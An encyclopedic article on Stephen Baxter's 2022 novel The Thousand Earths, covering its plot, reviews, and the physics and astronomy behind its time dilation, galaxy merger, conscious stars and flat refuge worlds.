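# Stephen Baxter's The Thousand Earths: Engineered Worlds and the Long Future of Intelligence

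## The novel, its author and Hackett's voyages

*The Thousand Earths* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Stephen Baxter, which Gollancz published in September 2022. It runs to nearly 600 pages and follows two people who live very far apart in time. John Hackett, an astronaut of the 22nd century, travels so close to the speed of light that millions and then billions of years pass on Earth while he ages very little. Mela is twelve when her story begins. Her flat, manufactured world is one of a thousand, and it is crumbling at its edge and has thirty years left. Both stories concern how long human beings, or any minds descended from them, could last in a universe whose stars are burning out.

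Born in Liverpool in 1957, Baxter took degrees in mathematics at Cambridge and engineering at Southampton, taught maths and physics, and worked in information technology before becoming a full-time author in 1995, according to *About the Author* on his official website. In 1991 he applied for the guest seat on the Mir space station that went to Helen Sharman, but fell "at an early hurdle". SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen* places him in the line of H. G. Wells, Olaf Stapledon and Arthur C. Clarke, British writers who set human affairs against evolutionary or cosmic time, and describes him as pessimistic about humanity's chances of triumph. In an interview for Suffolk Libraries' *Stephen Baxter*, he counted discoveries about the origin and future of the universe among the most significant of his lifetime and said they had shaped his fiction.

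The novel alternates between Hackett and Mela but does not reveal how their stories connect for most of its length. According to At Boundary's Edge's *Book Review The Thousand Earths by Stephen Baxter* (2023), neither story affects the other for some five hundred pages. In *Russell Letson Reviews The Thousand Earths by Stephen Baxter*, Letson describes Mela's half as part coming-of-age story and part slow disaster, and Hackett as a "temporal tourist" looking in on one future after another. Duncan Lunan (2023), whose review gives the fullest account of the plot, complained that the explanations arrive only in the last hundred pages. He liked the book better when he reread Hackett's chapters alone.

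### The mission to Andromeda

Hackett's story opens near Callisto, a moon of Jupiter, in the mid-22nd century. His former wife, Denise Libby, has spent a hundred days travelling from Earth to interview him before he leaves for the Andromeda galaxy with six others aboard the *Perseus*, humanity's first crewed starship. The mission's official purpose is scientific. Astronomers in the novel expect Andromeda to collide with the Milky Way in about five billion years, and Hackett wants an early look at an event that, as he tells Libby in the extract in BingeBooks' *The Thousand Earths*, "shapes every future you can conceive of".

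Libby suspects politics, with reason. Earth, acting through the United Nations, is close to war with the settlers of the asteroid belt over water, which people in space need for drinking, industry and fuelling fusion engines. The asteroids hold about a fifth as much water as Earth's oceans, but extraction is expensive, and Earth has put most of the water-rich bodies under environmental protection, citing possible traces of life. Earth also controls Mars, so the settlers could expand only outwards, to Jupiter's icy moons, but the UN got there first. Hackett compares the result to the early empires of the Near East, whose rulers held power over people by controlling irrigation water. The *Perseus* also affects the dispute, because its engine needs no water and so threatens the settlers' hold on supply.

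Hackett nevertheless wants the "water empire" to win, provided it can do so without fighting. He argues that exponential growth would consume the planets, moons and comets within "just a few millennia", so somebody has to regulate it, and the UN is able to. He gives no growth rate, but a rough check supports the claim. At one per cent a year, demand doubles about every seventy years and grows about 400-million-fold in two thousand. Baxter returned to the point in "Sustainability", a short 2023 piece in *The Works of Stephen Baxter* on his official website. It criticises a plan to supply humanity with as much energy as all the sunlight that falls on Earth, mainly from nuclear fusion. All the fusion fuel in the solar system would last such a civilisation tens of thousands of years at best, and perhaps only centuries after allowing for growth, waste and war. The arithmetic is good evidence that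 growth must stop, but not that the power already holding the water should be the one to stop it. When Libby asks whether the UN aren't "the bad guys", Hackett answers only that they are in a position to regulate, "in our time, anyhow".

His private reason is the death of Sarah, his and Libby's six-year-old niece. Ten years before the launch, she wandered off during a family holiday in northern England, the ground gave way beneath her, and she drowned at the bottom of a sinkhole. Hackett looked up the geology and learned that groundwater had been dissolving a layer of gypsum left by a sea that dried up a quarter of a billion years earlier, and that the roof of the cavity could have failed at any moment since. Libby tells him he is flying into the far future "because Sarah was killed by deep time". Hackett says he wants somebody to remember the girl for as long as is technically possible,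 which means as long as the Sun shines and after that as long as the stars shine. When Libby asks what happens after the stars, he grins and does not answer.

Baxter seems to have had his dead relatives in mind. Baxter (2024) dedicates the German edition of *The Thousand Earths* to the memory of his mother, grandmother and great-grandmother. All three were named Sarah, and his great-grandmother was born Sarah Hackett.

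Some people in the novel call the voyage a disguised suicide, and they can use the first news from the ship to support this view. When Hackett wakes from one of his regular periods of hibernation, he finds the other six people aboard dead, killed by malware planted before departure. He guesses that the saboteurs spared him to report the deaths and expected that one man could not finish the mission. He sends the bodies off in six directions, still in their sleep tanks, with markers showing where they came from, and flies on alone.

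### Ship time and Earth time

Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a return trip takes at least five million years by clocks on Earth. Hackett can live through it because less time passes aboard a ship travelling near light speed than on Earth, an effect called time dilation.

Philip Gibbs (1996), in an explanation of the relativistic rocket, works out how much less. Suppose the crew feel a constant acceleration *a*. After a time *T* on the ship's clock, starting from rest, they have covered a distance

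*d* = (*c*²/*a*) · [cosh(*aT*/*c*) − 1],

where *c* is the speed of light. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, grows exponentially once *aT*/*c* is large, so each further year of thrust multiplies the distance covered. A crew who mean to stop at their destination have to turn round at the midpoint and brake for as long as they accelerated. Each half of the trip then covers *d*/2, and solving for the time and doubling it gives

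*T* = (2*c*/*a*) · arccosh(1 + *ad*/2*c*²).

Measured in years and light-years, *c* equals 1 and one gravity is about 1.03. For Andromeda at one gravity, the bracketed term is about 1.29 million, its arccosh is about 14.8, and the trip takes roughly 29 years. At 2.5 gravities, it takes about 12 years.

Hackett tells Libby that the journey will take twelve years at a thrust of five gravities, but at that thrust it would take a little over six. Other numbers in the opening support the twelve years. He discovers the deaths ten years and five months after departure by Earth's clocks, when the ship is ten light-years out and eighteen months have passed on board. (Lunan gives this as ten years of ship time, which confuses the two clocks.) A steady 2.5 gravities reproduces both intervals almost exactly, whereas at five gravities the ship would have reached that point in eleven months of its own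 time, so the "five" looks like a slip.

The formula also explains how Hackett can later make much longer journeys without dying of old age, because ship time grows only with the logarithm of distance. At 2.5 gravities, travelling a thousand times further adds about five and a half years each way. Gibbs warns that the equations are no longer adequate beyond roughly a billion light-years, where the expansion of the universe matters, so they are only a rough guide to the later voyages.

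Fuel is a much harder problem than time. Gibbs considers a perfect rocket, which converts all its fuel to light and fires the light backward. To travel two million light-years at one gravity and stop at the destination, it would need 4.2 billion tonnes of fuel for every kilogram of payload. At the acceleration and distance that fit the *Perseus*, the same equation gives about 41 billion tonnes. No ship could carry that much, which is why writers and engineers turn to the ramscoop, a drive that collects energy or fuel from space as it travels.

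Baxter's scoop taps dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe, whereas the usual design gathers hydrogen for fusion. The scoop is wide enough for fifteen Earths in a row and consists of a mesh of threads with hexagonal gaps. A particle accelerator at each crossing of the threads fires sterile neutrinos, a hypothetical type of particle that hardly interacts with ordinary matter, into what Hackett calls the bulk. This is a space of more dimensions than ours, in which our universe floats like a membrane in water. Hackett says that currents in the bulk make the universe expand, and that the neutrinos give the ship access to them as "an inexhaustible source of propellant if you will". Lunan describes a dark-matter ramscoop of the kind in Baxter's previous novel, *Galaxias*, but Hackett clearly identifies the source as dark energy.

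The time dilation in the novel is textbook physics, but the machine that achieves it is invented. Hackett does not explain to Libby how tapping a current in the bulk pushes a ship forward, and he does not mention heat. Gibbs points out that after a few years at one gravity, the faint background radiation that fills space would appear so compressed ahead of the ship that it could melt any known material. At the midpoint of the flight to Andromeda, where a second aboard the *Perseus* corresponds to more than a month outside, the radiation ahead would have a temperature of about seventeen million degrees.

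### The stops

Libby never sees Hackett again. The account of what he finds on his returns comes mainly from Lunan, with details from Mark Yon's SFFWorld review, *The Thousand Earths by Stephen Baxter*.

| Time since departure | How Hackett gets there | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million years | To Andromeda and back | A changed Earth whose people live in untroubled ease and see his restlessness as a threat |
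| About 5 billion years | To the Perseus cluster of galaxies and back | The Milky Way and Andromeda have merged into one galaxy, Milkomeda. Earth has melted, most people with bodies live on Mars, and far more live as minds without bodies |
| About a trillion years | A collision disables his ship on a further voyage, and it drifts | The Sun is a white dwarf, Milkomeda is dying, and other galaxies have passed out of sight |
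| The age of the Thousand Earths | He travels among the new worlds in a smaller ship | A thousand flat worlds made from the material of Earth, Mela's among them |

At the first stop Hackett meets Rava Pogee, an astronaut who left Earth after he did, and Icsoba, who was born into the placid society he has come back to. Yon likens its people to the Eloi, the gentle and incurious descendants of humanity in Wells's *The Time Machine*. Both Pogee and Icsoba join him on his second voyage. Lunan writes that Hackett leaves because he is unhappy with this new version of humanity.

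Hackett has a different motive for his third voyage. By then humanity has tried to control which stars form in the merged galaxy, and has given up because the stars themselves resisted. Hackett sets out again to tell the people of five billion years later what happened. Yon sees him from here on mainly as a carrier of memories. This is close to what he promised Libby over the tea table, though he now does it on behalf of a species instead of one child. The accident then takes him two hundred times further than he meant to go.

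"Perimeter", a 2022 companion piece on Baxter's official website, may depict the trillion-year stop. In it, Hackett looks down from an orbiting habitat at an Earth without air or water, long since detached from a Sun that has shrunk to a dim point. A column of molten iron from the core is rising from a pit in the surface, and he realises that the people around him are taking the planet apart. Hackett had argued at Callisto that unchecked growth would use up the solar system, and he now sees Earth used as raw material, though this time to build a refuge.

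### Would they still be human?

Brian Clegg, reviewing the book in popsciencebooks' *The Thousand Earths (SF)*, enjoyed it but found its future humans implausible. He doubted that humanity would last so long, and doubted even more that it would do so with "only trivial genetic changes" and an unbroken history across many millions of years. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and has changed its way of life enormously in that time. A reader in NetGalley's page of advance reviews, *The Thousand Earths by Stephen Baxter*, made the same objection, describing the future humans as short and very sociable but otherwise much like us.

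The length of Hackett's first absence supports Clegg's view. Five million years is twenty-five times as long as our species has existed, and our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly that long ago. A civilisation that controlled its own genes could keep its bodies unchanged, but it would have to keep choosing to do so throughout that time.

Other readers had nearly the opposite impression. At Boundary's Edge found humans "barely recognisable as such" by the end of Hackett's journey. The two views may rest on different parts of the book. Letson agrees that humankind is still recognisable after five million years, but by the second stop most people have no bodies and live in the Substrate, a vast, partly organic network that holds the minds of the past and present. A continuous history is easier to believe, even over billions of years, if people can still consult the dead.

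Clegg's doubt has a more direct answer in the case of Mela's people, who are not the natural descendants of anybody Hackett met on the way. Lunan reports that the builders of the Thousand Earths deliberately populated them with unmodified humans, so the familiar quarrels and ambitions of Mela's family do not require evolution to have stopped for a trillion years. However, this does not explain the people of the first stop, and it requires the builders to have had an accurate pattern of the original human being to work from. Clegg's doubt then becomes whether records could survive that long, rather than whether bodies could.

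## The plan to remake the stars, and the stars' resistance

When Hackett returns from his second voyage, after about five billion years, the Milky Way and Andromeda have merged into one galaxy, Milkomeda. Lunan reports that no other intelligent life has been found on voyages through the Local Group, the small cluster to which both galaxies belonged, or far beyond it. Most people still live in the Solar System, and from there they run several enormous projects. The largest is to take control of the stars forming after the galaxies' collision and turn them into red dwarfs, small, dim stars that last for trillions of years. Left alone, many of the new stars would be heavier and burn out within a few billion years at most.

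The stars turn out to be alive and sentient, and they object to the plan. According to Lunan, they do not want all their descendants to be placid red dwarfs when at least half could have "a short life but a merry one". Humanity cannot win the war that follows, so it abandons the programme and accepts confinement to the Solar System and its surroundings.

### Will the galaxies merge?

Baxter's premise was close to textbook astronomy when he wrote the novel. Cox and Loeb (2007) simulated the two galaxies' motion in *The Collision Between The Milky Way And Andromeda* and found that they would probably collide within the Sun's lifetime. The collision would leave something like an elliptical galaxy, a rounded mass of stars without spiral arms, and the Sun would most likely be in its outskirts.

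The forecast depends on how fast Andromeda is moving sideways. It is approaching the Milky Way at about 110 kilometres per second, but with enough sideways motion the two would swing past each other. Astronomers measure the sideways motion by tracking Andromeda's stars, which shift across the sky by less than a ten-thousandth of an arcsecond a year. In 2012, a team using the Hubble Space Telescope put the sideways speed at only about 17 kilometres per second, so a merger in roughly six billion years seemed inevitable.

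Sawala, Delhomelle and colleagues (2024) cut the odds of a merger between the Milky Way and Andromeda to about even in *Apocalypse When?*, which *Nature Astronomy* published in 2025. They used newer data from Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping satellite, and calculated 50,000 possible futures, varying the masses, positions and speeds within the errors of measurement. Earlier forecasts had relied on the most likely values. They also included the pull of two smaller galaxies. M33, which lies near Andromeda, made a merger more likely, and the Large Magellanic Cloud, a satellite of the Milky Way, made it less likely. With both included, the two big galaxies merged within ten billion years in just over half of the runs.

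Later work has moved the odds back towards a merger. In *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation after correcting an inconsistency in Gaia's measurements. The correction lowered Andromeda's sideways speed from about 76 to about 47 kilometres per second and raised the probability of a merger to 90 per cent, with a median date 6.5 billion years from now. The result is still sensitive to small errors, and the probability runs from about 65 to 100 per cent across the range of speeds that fit the data well.

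Most such simulations leave out the expansion of the universe. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Hubble Expansion on the Future Merger*, tested whether this matters. Expansion made almost no difference when Andromeda's sideways speed was low, but above about 66 kilometres per second it delayed the merger and sometimes prevented it. Wu and colleagues' estimate of the sideways speed is below that threshold, although its error range extends slightly above it.

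Better measurements may come soon. Wu and colleagues expected Gaia's fourth data release to help, and the European Space Agency published it on 2 December 2026, according to Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026). The release contains only half of the mission's observations, according to ESA's *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*, so more data are still to come.

A merger is therefore likely, but Baxter's date looks early, because in Wu and colleagues' model the galaxies first pass close to each other after about 5.3 billion years. They would probably still be approaching each other when Hackett came home, with no wave of new stars to manage.

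### What a red dwarf offers

A star's lifetime depends on how much fuel it has and how fast it burns it. The fuel increases in proportion to the star's mass, but the brightness increases much faster, roughly as mass to the power of 3.5. Dividing fuel by brightness gives a rule of thumb for the lifetime:

*t* ≈ 10 billion years × *M*^(−2.5),

where *M* is the star's mass in Suns. A star of ten solar masses lasts about 30 million years, and a star of one tenth of a solar mass lasts about three trillion.

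The rule underestimates how long the smallest stars last. Laughlin, Bodenheimer and Adams modelled them in *The End of the Main Sequence* (1997) and found that a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts about six trillion years, and lighter stars last longer. These stars churn all the way through, so fresh hydrogen keeps reaching the centre and they can burn nearly all of it. The Sun will burn only about a tenth of its hydrogen before it leaves its stable phase.

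If engineers divided a gas cloud that was about to form one star of ten solar masses into a hundred red dwarfs, they would get light for 100,000 times as long. By the rule of thumb they would gain no extra energy, since the dwarfs together would shine only a hundred-thousandth as brightly as the single star. But a civilisation could live beside a red dwarf for trillions of years, whereas it cannot easily store a massive star's output for that long. About three quarters of the stars in the Milky Way are already red dwarfs, so the programme would save only the gas that goes into the others.

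Scientists have made related proposals for stars that already exist. In 1985 the American physicist David Criswell coined the term "star lifting" for removing gas from a star, for example by driving it out at the poles with magnetic fields. In *Lazarus Stars* (2023), Matthew Scoggins and David Kipping modelled stars from which a civilisation removes mass at the rate needed to cancel their natural brightening. They found that this could add billions of years to the life of a star like the Sun.

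Stripping the Sun down to a red dwarf would be a much bigger job. It would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in tens of millions of years, though that is a short time compared with the trillions of years gained. Baxter's engineers instead intervene while the stars are forming, when the gas is still spread out and gravity holds it less tightly. This should take far less energy per star, but they have to do it across a whole galaxy.

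### Other minds in plain sight

The discovery that the stars are alive also bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a large, old universe shows no sign of other intelligent life. Baxter has written about the paradox throughout his career, including in his *Manifold* novels (1999 to 2001), which explore its implications through a series of alternate histories and, according to SF Encyclopedia, reach no final answer that humans could understand. At a British Interplanetary Society meeting in 2011, he sorted most of the proposed solutions into three groups: aliens are here, they exist but have not communicated, or they do not exist. According to Long and Osborne, who chaired the meeting, he also said the paradox had become a great generator of plots.

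Most reviewers avoid giving away the solution in *The Thousand Earths*. Mark Yon of SFFWorld says only that an ingenious one arrives midway through the book. A Goodreads reader hinted at it in August 2022, writing, "Think Stapledon and Herschel." The astronomer William Herschel believed that the Sun was inhabited, and Olaf Stapledon wrote about conscious stars. Together with Lunan's account of the plot, the hint suggests that people had been looking at the other intelligence without recognising it. If so, the stars belong among Baxter's aliens who exist but have not communicated. That would explain only part of the silence, because a galaxy of thinking stars could still have other inhabited planets, and the reviewers do not report why Baxter's has none.

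In *Galaxias* (2021), the other intelligence reveals itself before humanity has left the Solar System. The Sun vanishes during a total eclipse in January 2057 and returns 24 hours later (Letson, 2022, *Russell Letson Reviews Galaxias by Stephen Baxter*). Earth travels in a straight line for that day, which permanently alters its orbit. The characters conclude that the disappearance was a warning from a single mind that spans the galaxy.

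Lunan (2022), in *Book Review Galaxias by Stephen Baxter*, explains the motive attributed to the mind. The mind arose about ten billion years ago in the ocean of a water-covered planet and spread across the Milky Way. After seeing a few spacefaring species ruin the planetary systems around them, it decided to stop any others from doing so. Humanity plans to show that it is no threat by moving the whole Solar System out of the galactic disc, which by a first estimate would take 100 million years.

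In both *Galaxias* and *The Thousand Earths*, an older power limits human expansion and humanity gives way. The stars of *The Thousand Earths* have a much better claim to self-defence, because they are resisting a project that is already under way and directed at their offspring, whereas the entity Galaxias punishes humans for what they might do, judging by other species.

### Stapledon's stars and Matloff's test

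The idea of conscious stars comes from Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. His stars move around the galaxy by choice, as if in a dance. Unaware of this, the civilised worlds trap starlight on a vast scale and break up unsuitable stars for their energy. When they try to send a star out of the galaxy, it explodes, and other stars later explode too. In the section *Disaster in Our Galaxy*, stars also throw out plumes of fire that sweep planets away. The worlds cannot explain any of this with their astronomy. They set about exploding all the remaining stars, hoping to make them safe and then use them as suns again.

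Baxter's war has a similar cause, since his humans also treat living stars as raw material. But it ends with the humans merely withdrawing, whereas Stapledon's worlds and stars eventually become partners.

Gregory Matloff, a physicist at New York City College of Technology, tried to make Stapledon's idea testable. He usually wrote about space technology, but he chose this subject for a 2011 meeting in Stapledon's honour, as he recalls in *Conscious Stars Revisited* (Matloff, 2015). Baxter spoke about the Fermi paradox at the same meeting.

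Stars orbit the centres of their galaxies faster than the gravity of visible matter can explain, and most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter, an unseen substance. Matloff asked whether the stars might instead be steering themselves. He calculated that if a star like the Sun used a jet of gas as fast as the solar wind to change its speed by 100 kilometres per second over a billion years, it would use up a quarter of its mass. All of the star's light, focused in one direction, would provide only about a fifth of the necessary push.

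He therefore turned to psychokinesis, the supposed power of a mind to move matter directly, which mainstream physics does not accept. He also proposed that quantum effects in the bonds between atoms give every molecule a trace of consciousness. Hot blue stars contain few or no molecules, so only cooler stars could steer.

He could therefore look for a change in stars' motions at the temperature where molecules appear. Astronomers have known of such a change, called Parenago's discontinuity, since the 1950s. It appears at about the Sun's temperature in the Hipparcos satellite's measurements of more than 5,000 nearby stars. Matloff took it to mean that cool red stars travel around the galaxy faster than hot blue ones.

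Binney and colleagues, who analysed the Hipparcos data, attributed the change to age. Gravity from passing objects gradually disturbs a star's orbit, so old stars move less regularly than young ones. Hot blue stars burn out quickly, so any we can see are young, while cool stars include many old ones. The change comes near the Sun's type because, by the lifetime formula, Sun-like stars last about ten billion years, roughly the age of the galaxy's disc. Nearly all cooler stars have survived, so among them the average age stops rising, and so does the irregularity of their motions.

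Matloff objected that stars in our neighbourhood hardly ever pass close enough to disturb one another. This is true, but astronomers attribute most of the disturbance to giant gas clouds and the galaxy's spiral arms, which are far more massive than single stars. In the Geneva-Copenhagen survey of about 14,000 stars broadly similar to the Sun, Nordström and colleagues (2004) also found that older stars have more varied speeds, a pattern that age explains but molecules do not.

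Matloff's reading has a further problem. His graph plots the Sun's motion relative to each group of stars, so a higher value for red stars means that the Sun is outpacing them. On average, the red stars orbit slightly more slowly than the blue stars.

Matloff did not claim to have proved that stars are conscious. He acknowledged that galaxy clusters also lack enough visible matter to hold together, which his hypothesis does not address. He hoped that Gaia would confirm or refute Parenago's discontinuity, but confirmation would not show which of the two explanations is right, since the discontinuity is real under both.

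Baxter may well have heard the paper, which Long read on Matloff's behalf, but that does not show that he used it. He could have drawn on *Star Maker* instead. The novel's afterword lists more than half a dozen sources, according to Letson, who does not name them.

### Who should decide?

The human case for the programme is that it would give light to everyone who might live over the next several trillion years, including the dead of earlier ages, whose minds survive in the Substrate. Before anyone knew that the stars were alive, there was little reason to object. Gas clouds have no interests, and fuel is wasted when most of a galaxy's gas burns in bright, short-lived stars.

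The stars object to humans deciding what kind of lives the stars' descendants will have. The plan would also create far more star life, which complicates the objection. Where nature would have made one star of ten solar masses, there would be a hundred red dwarfs, each lasting 100,000 times as long, for a total of ten million times as many years of life. If long lives are what matter, the stars should welcome the plan. If a star's experience instead depends on how much energy it burns, the two futures contain about the same amount of experience and differ only in pace. Lunan's phrase about a short and merry life suggests that the stars care about the pace, and they are better placed than humans to know what makes a star's life good.

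The stars cannot consult their unborn descendants either. If the clouds are left alone, which stars form is a matter of chance, and the bright ones use up gas that could have supported other minds for trillions of years. Sharing the clouds might have given both sides much of what they wanted, but Lunan mentions no negotiation. Humanity stops because it would lose the war, so the outcome does not show that the stars were right.

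The reviewer at At Boundary's Edge concludes, more bleakly, that the universe is made for stars and humans are "just parasites that stumbled into existence". The plot better supports the part about parasites. People live off starlight and give nothing back, but the stars' power to protect themselves is not evidence that the universe was made for them. At Callisto, Hackett defended the UN's hold on water because it could limit growth. Five billion years later, it is the stars that can limit growth, and all of humanity is in the position of the asteroid settlers.

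## The Thousand Earths: how the refuge works and how its purpose is lost

About a trillion years after Hackett first left home, people take Earth apart and remake it as the thousand lens-shaped discs of the novel's title. In Lunan's account, each disc rests on a larger disc of a material called Substrate, which it consumes for energy, and the builders populate it with unmodified humans. Each disc lasts ten million years. As it breaks up, an organised evacuation is supposed to spread its people over the other discs, while the builders add new ones. They expect this to keep humanity alive for a hundred trillion years, and hope to work out in that time what to do when the stars are gone.

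Mela knows almost none of this. At school she has learned to picture the Earths, including her own, as flat panels fixed to the inside of a huge imaginary sphere. In the extract at BingeBooks, she sees them from a hill as blue dots in front of crimson stars. Each has a wider silvery glimmer around it, which is probably the rim of the Substrate below. Daylight crosses each world on its own cycle, so at any moment some are bright and others dim.

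### Two meanings of "Substrate"

The Substrate, which is the network of bodiless minds at Hackett's second stop, is the material under the ground on the Thousand Earths, where it supplies both energy and gravity. Lunan spent a long time wondering how a flat world could pull as hard as Earth does, until he learned on page 493 that the cause is "a Substrate field of some kind. Don't ask." His question was reasonable, because a wide slab of matter as dense as Earth would have to be more than 4,000 kilometres thick to produce normal gravity at its surface. That thickness is about three times the likely width of Mela's world.

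Neither Lunan nor the other reviewers explain how the network of minds relates to the fuel. If the builders made the discs' foundations out of the network, each Earth may be burning the medium that holds the dead, and an evacuation would have to save the dead as well. If the builders only reused the network's name for a related technology, the dead are somewhere else or gone. Clegg mentions a single technological device, presumably the Substrate, that gives the novel's humanity some of its continuity. It would preserve that continuity poorly if it were also burned as fuel.

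### Ten billion worlds

Each disc lasts ten million years, so keeping a thousand going means adding a new one every 10,000 years on average. Over a hundred trillion years, that comes to ten billion discs.

The failures also have to be spread out over time. If the builders finished the first thousand discs together and gave them equal amounts of fuel, all thousand would fail together, and nobody would have anywhere to go. With the ages properly staggered, an evacuation puts only a light burden on the remaining discs, since a failing disc with ten million people would send about ten thousand to each.

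Energy is less of a problem than it looks. A disc 660 kilometres in radius, the size the next calculation suggests for Mela's, might need as much daylight per square metre as Earth absorbs from the Sun. If the Substrate turned matter completely into energy, ten million years of that daylight would use up about as much mass as a cubic kilometre of water. If all ten billion discs were this size, together they would need about a sixth of the Moon's mass.

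Material for the ground is harder to find. If the builders divided the whole Earth among ten billion such discs, each would get a layer eight centimetres thick. So they would have to build new worlds from the wreckage of old ones, or bring in vastly more material from elsewhere.

### The Tide

Mela's people call the destruction of their world the Tide, and the retreating edge of the land the Perimeter. Letson says the land recedes by a predictable 60 metres a day. That is about 660 kilometres in thirty years, which would be the distance from the centre to the edge when the story opens. The extract describes a river 1,200 kilometres long, running from the mountains at the centre to the Perimeter. The two figures are consistent if the river winds a good deal, as it does near Mela's home.

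A world of that radius has about 1.4 million square kilometres of land, roughly as much as France, Spain and Germany combined. Because most of a disc's area is near its rim, land disappears fastest at the start if the rim retreats at a steady rate. With *y* years left, the fraction of land remaining is (*y*/30)².

| Years left | Distance from centre to edge | Land remaining | Crowding if nobody dies |
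|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 660 km | All | 1× |
| 21 | 460 km | 49% | 2× |
| 10 | 220 km | 11% | 9× |
| 5 | 110 km | 3% | 36× |
| 1 | 22 km | 0.1% | 900× |

Half the land is gone in under nine years, and only a ninth is left when the last ten years begin. This may be why Letson describes the disaster as first creeping and then galloping, even though the edge moves at a constant speed.

The edge cannot always have moved so fast, or the disc would have vanished within decades of its construction. The publisher, Orion Books, says the loss began at ten metres a year and accelerated. Even ten metres a year would remove 100,000 kilometres over ten million years, and would destroy a disc of this size in 66,000 years. The Tide must therefore have begun in the last one per cent of the disc's life. Dan Hartland writes in the British Science Fiction Association's *BSFA Review* that the pace is still increasing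 during Mela's lifetime. If so, the figures that assume a steady pace are only approximate.

The calendar on Mela's Earth counts down to the year the planet will end. In the German edition, Baxter (2024), Mela is twelve when her fifteen-year-old brother Tabor tells her and her twin sister Ish what the school reveals only to older pupils, that Earths die and theirs has thirty years left. Ish calls him a liar. Mela had never asked what the year numbers meant, but she sees at once that he must be right, because this is Year 30 and last year was Year 31.

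Tabor also says that astronomers have records of other Earths dying, though none has died in the children's lifetime. On the builders' schedule, only one Earth should die every 10,000 years, so records of several deaths would have to go back much further than any writing we have. Either Mela's people have inherited extraordinarily old archives or the discs are failing too often. Baxter's summary on his official website supports the second explanation, since it describes the Thousand Earths in general as failing, not just Mela's.

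A simpler reason may be that Mela lives near the end of the period the builders planned for, when new discs might no longer be coming. Several readers on Goodreads' *Die tausend Erden* page say the story spans a hundred trillion years, which would place her that late.

Ish counts the Earths in the sky as a hobby, and her record is 124. Tabor thinks this is stupid because the Earths die anyway. But if some have died, a full count could help show whether anyone is still replacing them.

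### Mela and the Immies

When Mela's parents take her to see the Perimeter, she finds a lawn that stops beyond a crimson rope, with a featureless pearly light where the land should continue. A torn fence hangs over the edge, and half a house stands nearby. The people who lived in such houses are walking inland. Townspeople call them Immigrants, or "Immies", and Mela has grown up thinking of them as a flood that comes up the river and has to be managed, so she is startled to hear Ish call them poor.

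Both her parents make their living from the flood. Her mother, Salja, trades in property before the Tide takes it, according to Mark Yon at SFFWorld. The market is odd because everyone can work out when a plot will cease to exist. At 60 metres a day, land 330 kilometres from the centre has fifteen years left, so buying it is more like taking a lease. Refugees arriving from further out push up the price of the land that will last longest, and anyone who bought it early can profit.

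Mela's father, Tenn, is a magistrate in the river town of Procyon. He keeps tables of the Immigrants' ages, sex ratio, skills and money, and helps to decide who gets a permit. Doctors, teachers and people with cash may stay. Most others have to go on upstream, where he expects them to find even less refuge. He will not tell Mela what happens to a third group, whom the town does not allow to pass through. Baxter makes it clear that every case troubles Tenn, but that he still stamps the papers.

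In his afterword, which Lunan quotes, Baxter says he based these scenes partly on real cases of people being driven from their homes, and tried to treat them with respect. Letson names three of the models: the Trail of Tears, the United States' removal of the Cherokee and other nations from their lands in the 1830s; the Second World War; and the partition of India in 1947. In all three, people drove out other people, whereas nobody on Mela's world causes the Tide. Hartland reads her world as a counterpart of climate change, though people are to blame for climate change. The historical models are most visible in how the authorities treat those who flee, with papers, camps and guarded borders.

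Lunan points out a grimmer difference, which is that real refugees at least have solid ground under them and some reach safety. A permit to stay in Procyon lasts only until the Perimeter gets there, and then Tenn's own family will need permits from somebody else.

One reviewer on NetGalley felt that Baxter had taken the politics out of forced migration and neglected how knowing the date of their death would affect people. The first complaint is hard to reconcile with Tenn's ledgers. The second is stronger, although the opening chapters touch on the subject. Tabor gloats that he will have lived three years longer than his sisters when the end comes, and Mela, at twelve, cannot feel any difference between thirty years and forever.

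For the rest of her story, she moves from town to town towards the centre as the land shrinks. There, an empire ruled from the city of Sirius holds on to power by any means. Baxter's website describes her mission as saving as many lives as she can for as long as she can. Lunan reports that Mela, Ish and their father are the only refugees who survive. The builders had intended Avatars to help them, but none does, and Lunan suspects that the Empire has got rid of the Avatars.

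If so, the Empire destroyed the one service its subjects could not do without, probably to protect its own power. An organised evacuation would have emptied the country it ruled, and anyone who could offer people a way off the world would have had more authority than an empress.

### Who remembers the plan?

Mela's people have two main religions, and both preserve pieces of a history that nobody understands. The Perseids, among them Tenn, take their name from Hackett's ship, the *Perseus*. According to the German publisher's description, Perseus has become a kind of god who has been missing for thousands of years. Salja is a Starrist, and her faith holds that the stars matter more than the Earths and think things to one another. In the novel the stars do think, and their opposition once forced humanity to abandon its plan for them. The place names Sirius and Procyon are also relics, taken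 from bright stars in the original Earth's skies that would have burned out within a few billion years.

Tenn tells his children that the two faiths describe the same universe and the same history, and disagree only about which parts are important. Yon sums up the difference as Perseid "human warmth" against Starrist "cosmic austerity". It has caused wars, as well as family quarrels over what sort of funeral to give a great-aunt. Lunan calls the religion a complete fake that misleads both the people and the reader about what the Substrate is. "Fake" seems too strong for beliefs with this much truth in them, but he is right that they are of little use, because they preserve the names without the instructions.

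Baxter had worked on a real version of this problem. In *Project Icarus*, Baxter (2010) considered an uncrewed probe that might take a century to reach a nearby star. An earlier British study, Project Daedalus, had allowed about a generation. Over a century, the technology and culture of the people supporting the probe from home would change greatly, so he recommended making the mission as future-proof as possible. According to a later article on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, the Icarus team never completed a design.

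Baxter's earlier paper "A Human Galaxy", as Centauri Dreams summarises it, distinguishes three spans of time over which a purpose might last. In "conscious time", up to a few centuries, people can deliberately pursue a goal that their predecessors set. In "dreaming time", which covers thousands of years, they are held together by something closer to faith, such as the Romans' idea of themselves, and Baxter suggested that we might build starships as we once built cathedrals. In "genetic time", the million years or so needed to settle the galaxy, travellers might maintain their ships as unthinkingly as a bower bird builds her nest, and it would no longer make sense to speak of a purpose.

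By this measure, the Thousand Earths require far too much of people. The evacuations are about four hundred generations apart, and the 10,000 years between them are ten times as long as the Roman dominance Baxter gives as his example of dreaming time.

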